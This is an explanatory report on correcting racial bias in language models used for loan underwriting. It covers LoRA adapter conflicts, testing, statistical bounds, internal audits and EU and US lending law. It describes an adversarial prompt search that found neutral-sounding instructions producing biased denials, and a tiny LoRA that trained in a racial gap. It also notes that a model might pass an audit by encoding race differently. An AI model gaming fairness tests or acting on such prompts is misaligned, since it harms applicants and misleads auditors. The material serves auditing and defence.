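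The bank should also be careful about training on text its own model wrote, such as old denial letters. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), models trained repeatedly on synthetic biographies became less fair before their scores on the usual measures of language quality fell much. A single good test result after an update may be luck. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the evaluation to get a reliable estimate.

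### Are models pulled back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation for this fragility. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. If a little new data disturbs the model, its compression of the earlier datasets gets worse at rates that satisfy, up to a constant factor,

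loss on alignment data / loss on pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data / size of alignment data

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the correction data, the model should lose its fit to the correction data roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two connected springs, where the weaker one stretches more under the same force.

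In one experiment, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on a larger number of positive reviews started out more positive, but they lost that positivity faster and ended up more negative. The early drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

This fits the theory, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Negative reviews would make a model more negative even without any pull from pretraining. Training on unrelated data would be a better test, because the content of the data would not explain a return to the old behaviour. The proof also assumes the model learns all its data together, but real training happens in stages, and the latest stage can have far more influence than its size suggests. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is an assumption about how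 the data are distributed.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses this account to explain which new examples do the most harm, namely those whose target answers differ sharply from the aligned model's predictions. For the bank, these might be past denials of applicants whom the corrected model would confidently approve. Reviewing those files before an update would make sense even if the elasticity theory were wrong.

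### When adapters are added together

An adapter can also fail without any further training, most simply when somebody forgets to load it. The underwriting model would still write fluent, plausible recommendations, but they would come from the uncorrected weights.

Combining adapters causes subtler problems. Suppose one row of a weight matrix computes an approval score from two numbers, the strength of the applicant's finances and a marker that is 1 for a minority neighbourhood and 0 otherwise. The base weights are [1, −0.6], so an applicant from a minority neighbourhood scores 0.6 points lower than one with the same finances from elsewhere. A debiasing LoRA adds [0, 0.6], which cancels the penalty.

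Another team trains a second LoRA on recent loan files. This adapter learns to give more weight to finances, but also learns a link between the neighbourhood and past denials. Its update is [0.5, −0.4]. The table shows the scores of two applicants whose financial strength is 2.

| Weights in use | Combined row | Other neighbourhood | Minority neighbourhood | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | [1, −0.6] | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
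| With the debiasing LoRA | [1, 0] | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| With both LoRAs | [1.5, −0.4] | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The second LoRA has cancelled two-thirds of the debiasing LoRA's effect without changing the debiasing LoRA itself. Even a small module can do this kind of damage, since a LoRA with only 5,888 weights created a racial gap in Gemma's approvals.

Engineers sometimes average adapters instead of adding them. Averaging these two gives [0.25, 0.1], which leaves a gap of 0.5. Even if the second adapter had ignored the neighbourhood completely, averaging would halve the correction and leave a gap of 0.3. Another mistake is to add the thin matrices before multiplying them:

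(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms mix parts of different adapters, and nobody trained them to do anything.

The bank can look for conflicts by multiplying the two updates entry by entry and adding up the results. Here that gives 0 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24. The negative result means the updates partly oppose each other. Only a test of the combined system can show that the adapters are compatible, because adapters in different layers can counteract each other even when this sum is zero. The bank could also train a fusion layer to combine the adapters, as in DAM and MAFIA, but that requires more training and testing.

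A new adapter in an earlier layer could also cause a gate to miss cases of bias it used to catch, if the gate's detector learned to recognise bias from the original system's hidden states and the adapter changes those states enough.

Replacing the base model can turn a good correction into a new bias. If the new model's weights were [1, −0.2], adding the old LoRA would give [1, 0.4], which favours the minority neighbourhood. If the new matrices had different dimensions, the LoRA wouldn't fit, and the failure would be obvious. Reusing a LoRA is more promising between closely related models. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found that its debiasing transferred between variants of a model, and interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning leaves biases from pretraining in place. The bank should still measure the gap again, because an adapter that fits the new model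 can correct its bias too much or too little.

### Withdrawing a faulty module

Because a module is separate, it is easy to remove as well as easy to lose. If the bank finds that the second LoRA has reopened the gap, it can remove that LoRA and return the row to [1, 0] without retraining the base model or the debiasing adapter.

A bank that fully fine-tunes its model can also revert to an earlier copy if it kept one. Doing so discards every change made since then, whereas separate adapters let the bank remove only the faulty adapter.

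Removing a module works this neatly only if the other modules don't depend on it. Suppose the bank trained its loan adapter on top of the debiasing adapter and later removed the debiasing adapter. The loan adapter would then receive hidden states unlike those it trained on, so its accuracy could change along with its fairness. And if the debiasing adapter is the faulty module, removing it brings back the bias it was meant to correct.

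### Correcting the bias in pretraining

Later training couldn't revive a bias that the base model had never learned. Yahia and colleagues conclude from their study of training checkpoints that debiasing has to happen during pretraining to be effective. Their evidence shows when bias arises better than it shows how to prevent it, because they compared existing pretraining mixtures and didn't test one built to remove stereotypes.

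Filtering training text for quality is not a reliable substitute for correcting bias. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. On StereoSet, it raised the score for both collections. A developer also can't rely on training several copies of a model and choosing the fairest. Across ten copies that differed only in their random seed, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4 points, but the copies closest to neutral on one benchmark were not the closest on the other.

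The plot-twist experiment offers some indirect support for starting earlier. Its control model is a simple case of correction in pretraining, because its data never contained twists. It was slower to learn to write twists than the models that had only been trained to avoid them. After 3,000 steps, however, it wrote them in 81% of its stories, about as often as the others. Leaving something out of pretraining may therefore only delay it if later training data include it.

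Stereotypes are also much harder to leave out of the training data than plot twists, because they are spread across ordinary text. Ji and colleagues call cleaning the pretraining data effective but not cost-effective. They used versions of TinyLlama, a model with about a billion weights, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. If the bank had 10,000 loan files of 1,000 tokens each, one pass through them would be 10 million tokens, 300,000 times fewer. A developer could spread the cost of pretraining over all its customers, but a single bank would have to pay it again for every attempt at a fairer mix of training data.

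## What follows for deploying a fine-tuned system?

A single bank can't afford to redo pretraining, so it will probably download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and add an adapter. Even if the adapter seems to close the approval gap, the bank still has to decide whether the system is ready for real applicants.

### Testing before release

The bank should first test the downloaded model without the adapter. If the model already treats matched applications equally, a debiasing adapter has nothing to correct and might create a gap in the other direction. If there is a gap, the bank needs to know its size to judge the adapter. If the base model is no use for this comparison (the base version of Gemma approved everyone), the bank can use the instruction-tuned version.

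The next test should use the exact system that will run, with the same weights, adapters, gate setting and prompt. Testing the parts separately isn't enough, because one adapter can cancel another's effect.

The prompt can matter a great deal. Tripathy and Buckmann used a second model, Gemma 4 31B, to rewrite their mortgage model's instructions and search for wordings that lowered approvals for Black-named applicants while leaving approvals for White-named ones roughly unchanged. They ran the search four times and tested the best prompt from each run on 500 new pairs.

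| Run | Applicants the prompt favoured | White-named, approved | Black-named, approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with "social credibility", judged partly by name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Those whose name and location fit the area's successful homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | Those whose career and home resemble the lender's most stable past borrowers | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | Those whose profile feels familiar | 19.6% | 17.8% |

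Gemma refused when openly told to deny Black applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann stress that none of the four prompts explicitly encouraged racial bias. But the two with the largest gaps told the model to consider the applicant's name, which a bank's prompt should never do. The third is more worrying, because it doesn't mention names and a risk manager could write something similar in good faith. The gap in the fourth run was only nine applicants out of 500. The bank should treat the system as new after any edit to the prompt and test it again.

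Tripathy and Buckmann also kept 40% of the names and applicant profiles out of the search and used them only to compare the finalists, in case a prompt had done well in the search by luck. The bank needs to separate its data in the same way. If its engineers keep adjusting the adapter until it passes a fixed set of applications, they learn only that it works on that set. Before they see the results, they should also decide how large a gap is acceptable.

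Besides swapping names, the bank should test indirect cues to race, such as neighbourhoods and letters written in dialect, and compare the reasons given for denials. It should also test incomplete files and applicants from a stereotyped group who have defaulted, and measure accuracy as well as the gap between groups.

### What 1,500 clean pairs show

Suppose the bank tests 1,500 matched pairs and finds no biased reversals, meaning no pair in which the model approves the White-named version and denies the Black-named one. The true rate of such reversals could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of finding none in n independent pairs is

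(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of 1,500 pairs finds no biased denials, the upper bound on the rate of biased denials is about 0.2%. Among a million similar Black applicants, that result would be compatible with up to 2,000 biased denials. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 pairs with no biased denials.

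The mortgage study found 22 reversals in 1,500 pairs and no significant gap in approval rates, but this doesn't show that there is no gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, so the test can't rule out seven fewer approvals per thousand Black applicants.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, which may not be true. Tripathy and Buckmann used only 15 names per group, so each name appeared in about 100 pairs. If a model penalised only a few names, the number of names would matter more than the number of pairs. Finding no penalty for any of 15 names still leaves an upper bound of about 18% on the share of names that the model penalises.

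Pairs near the approval threshold are more informative than others because a small bias can reverse only close decisions. If 150 of the 1,500 pairs are close and the test finds no reversals, the upper bound on the reversal rate is about 2% for close cases, ten times the overall bound. The bank should therefore include extra applicants near the threshold.

Even a large test measures bias only on applications like the ones it includes. Finding no bias on short invented files like the mortgage study's wouldn't show how the model handles a real file with bank statements and letters.

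### After release

The bank should rerun the full tests after any change to the system, including changes that other teams make. It also needs a quick check that the correction is active. Its engineers could keep a few dozen applications that the corrected and uncorrected models score clearly differently, and run them each time the system starts. If the scores match the uncorrected model's, the adapter hasn't loaded. The system should then send applications to human underwriters or to the last version that passed, and never to the uncorrected model.

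Real applications are a better sample than invented ones. For each real file, the bank could run a copy with a different name and record whether the recommendation changes. The copy would have no effect on the applicant and would require one extra model call. The bank would have to replace the name everywhere, including in letters and bank statements, to keep the copy consistent.

If human reviewers see only the applications that the model marks as uncertain, they will miss denials that are confident but unfair, so they should also review a random sample of confident denials. Reviewers can be biased, so the bank should compare their decisions across groups as well.

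### Should the bank audit the model's hidden states?

With access to the weights, the bank can also run probes and causal tests before and after the correction. Tripathy and Buckmann want such tests to become a normal part of fairness audits. They suggest regulators could require suppliers to add the average difference between groups to the hidden states at the layers that matter most for the decision, and to show that outcomes don't systematically change. They also propose testing whether a model's fairness withstands hostile prompts, further fine-tuning and model updates.

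The main argument for internal audits is that testing a model's answers covers only the cases someone thought to try. An internal test might reveal a link between race and the decision, as steering may have done in Gemma, before a real application triggers it. For example, if an update brought the model's representation of race closer to its representation of credit risk, the bank could add more neighbourhood tests before any applicant was affected.

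One objection to steering tests is their cost. Steering 200 applications at 24 layers and seven strengths, as in the mortgage study, takes 33,600 runs, compared with 3,000 for the matched pairs. That is affordable for a model of this size, so specialists who can interpret the results probably cost more than the runs.

A more serious problem is that nobody has established how much steering a fair model should withstand, and strong enough steering will probably change any model's decisions. The result also depends on the layer, so a supplier could report no effect by steering only layers that don't respond. If steering makes the model stop answering properly, as it did with Llama, the result is neither a pass nor a fail. The evidence comes from just three models. Also, a supplier that trained its model to pass one internal test might only teach it to encode race differently.

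A requirement to withstand fine-tuning looks even harder to meet. The tiny LoRA that created a racial gap in Gemma cost less than a dollar in computing time to train. Anyone who can change a model's weights can probably train a bias into it, so a strict requirement might exclude every open-weight model. Restricting who can change the bank's system seems more practical.

A bank that rents a closed model also cannot run an internal audit, because the developer keeps the weights private. The bank would have to rely on the developer's own audit.

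For now, internal tests are more useful for deciding what to test next than for passing or failing a system. If a result is worrying, the bank should run more matched applications with the relevant cue and use the system's decisions on them to determine whether to release it.

### Who answers for what?

Suppose one firm supplies the base model, another sells the adapter, and the bank runs the two together. An update to the base model then reopens the approval gap. Each supplier may be able to show that its own part passed its tests, because the fault lies in the combination. The bank's contracts should therefore specify who tests what, along the following lines.

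| Party | What it should provide | Likely role under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Numbered versions, notice of changes, information about training | Provider of the model |
| Seller of the adapter | The exact base version and gate settings it tested, results for each group, known failures | Provider of the system, if it sells a complete underwriting system |
| Bank | Tests of the full combination, human review, records of decisions | Deployer, and also provider if it builds the system itself |

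The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models and for the systems that firms build with them. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for a model after someone fine-tunes it. The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines. According to its *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

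A bank's adapter would fall far below that threshold. Google trained Gemma-3-12B on 12 trillion tokens. For a model of a given size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the threshold would be around 4 trillion tokens. If the bank's loan files come to 10 million tokens, one pass through them would be 1/400,000 of that. If the bank can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training took, it can use a fixed threshold instead. Freshfields, another law firm, puts this at a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models without systemic risk. The bank's training run would take roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ operations.

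The bank is still responsible for the underwriting system. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the developer keeps the duties for the model, while the firm that builds it into a system takes on the duties for the system. A bank that buys an adapter and assembles the system itself would probably have the duties of both provider and deployer.

### European rules on bias

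The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Article 10, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, also requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative". A bank can check this for its loan files but usually not for the pretraining text, so it has to rely more heavily on tests of the finished system. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, explains that deployers must also assess a credit system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

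As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, after delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies that will assess compliance. The new date for credit systems is 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. A bank can't measure its approval gap among real applicants without knowing their ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. Under Article 4a of the EU AI Act, providers and deployers may process such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. The bank would therefore have to explain why it can't rely on invented matched applications. One good reason is that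 they can't show whether real applicants who would have repaid were denied more often in one group.

Article 4a also forbids giving other parties access to the sensitive data. The bank couldn't give the adapter's seller a file of applicants labelled by ethnicity, so it would have to run those tests itself. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends, which makes later retesting harder.

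### American rules on bias

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For decades, federal regulators also applied it to disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy harms one group more than others without a legitimate business reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), ended this practice, effective July 2026. Under the rule, a neutral criterion violates the Act only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

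The rule may not last. Fair housing groups sued over it in Washington in May (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*), and two other organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

The change matters less for a mortgage lender than it might seem, because the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, still allows disparate-impact claims. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes that states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also keep strict rules. The lender therefore still needs to test for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Tests with matched names can reveal whether similar applicants are treated differently. To test for disparate impact, the lender has to compare approval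 rates across groups and check whether each criterion behind a gap, such as postcode, has a business justification.

The law also affects which module the bank can use. According to the CFPB's official commentary, a statistically sound credit scoring system may include age as a variable but no other protected characteristic. A gate like FairNet's, which would switch on a correction based on an applicant's estimated race, looks hard to reconcile with the commentary, even though it is meant to help. A module that keeps race out of the decision seems safer. A lender may still test itself using some protected information that it can't consider when evaluating an applicant.

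The CFPB also holds each lender responsible for validating its scoring system on its own data, and for revalidating it often enough to show that it still predicts risk. This applies even if the lender developed the system from several lenders' pooled data, so a lender probably can't rely on an adapter supplier's test report alone.

Colorado has made its AI law less demanding. A 2024 law would have required firms to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops that duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It covers lending decisions from 1 January 2027 and focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. A lawsuit by xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act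 Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### When another remedy is better

A different base model is worth trying if the adapter closes the gap only by making the system less accurate, or if another model has a smaller gap to begin with. Since both models may have learned the same stereotype, the bank should compare their uncorrected gaps before training anything.

If the correction works for names but fails for neighbourhoods or letters, the bank could have the model only extract figures from payslips and bank statements, instead of recommending approval or denial. An employee can check an extracted income against the payslip, but can't check a general impression of creditworthiness in the same way. Bias could still enter, as it did when models flagged deposits from senders with non-English names, so the extracted figures need matched tests too.

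For the credit decision itself, a language model may be the wrong tool. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models typically do worse than established statistical models on structured data, such as tables of incomes and credit scores. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a few inputs into a probability, doesn't need the applicant's name, and the bank can inspect every weight. It can still discriminate through postcodes or learn from unfair past decisions, and researchers have found bias in existing credit algorithms. But if postcodes have too much influence, the bank can see this in the weights and remove them from the inputs, without having to infer their influence from probes and steering.

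Apart from the name, every detail in the mortgage study's test files would fit in a spreadsheet, so the bank would have little reason to use a language model for files like those. It has a better reason when a file includes text that adds information to the numbers, such as a letter explaining why the applicant missed a payment.
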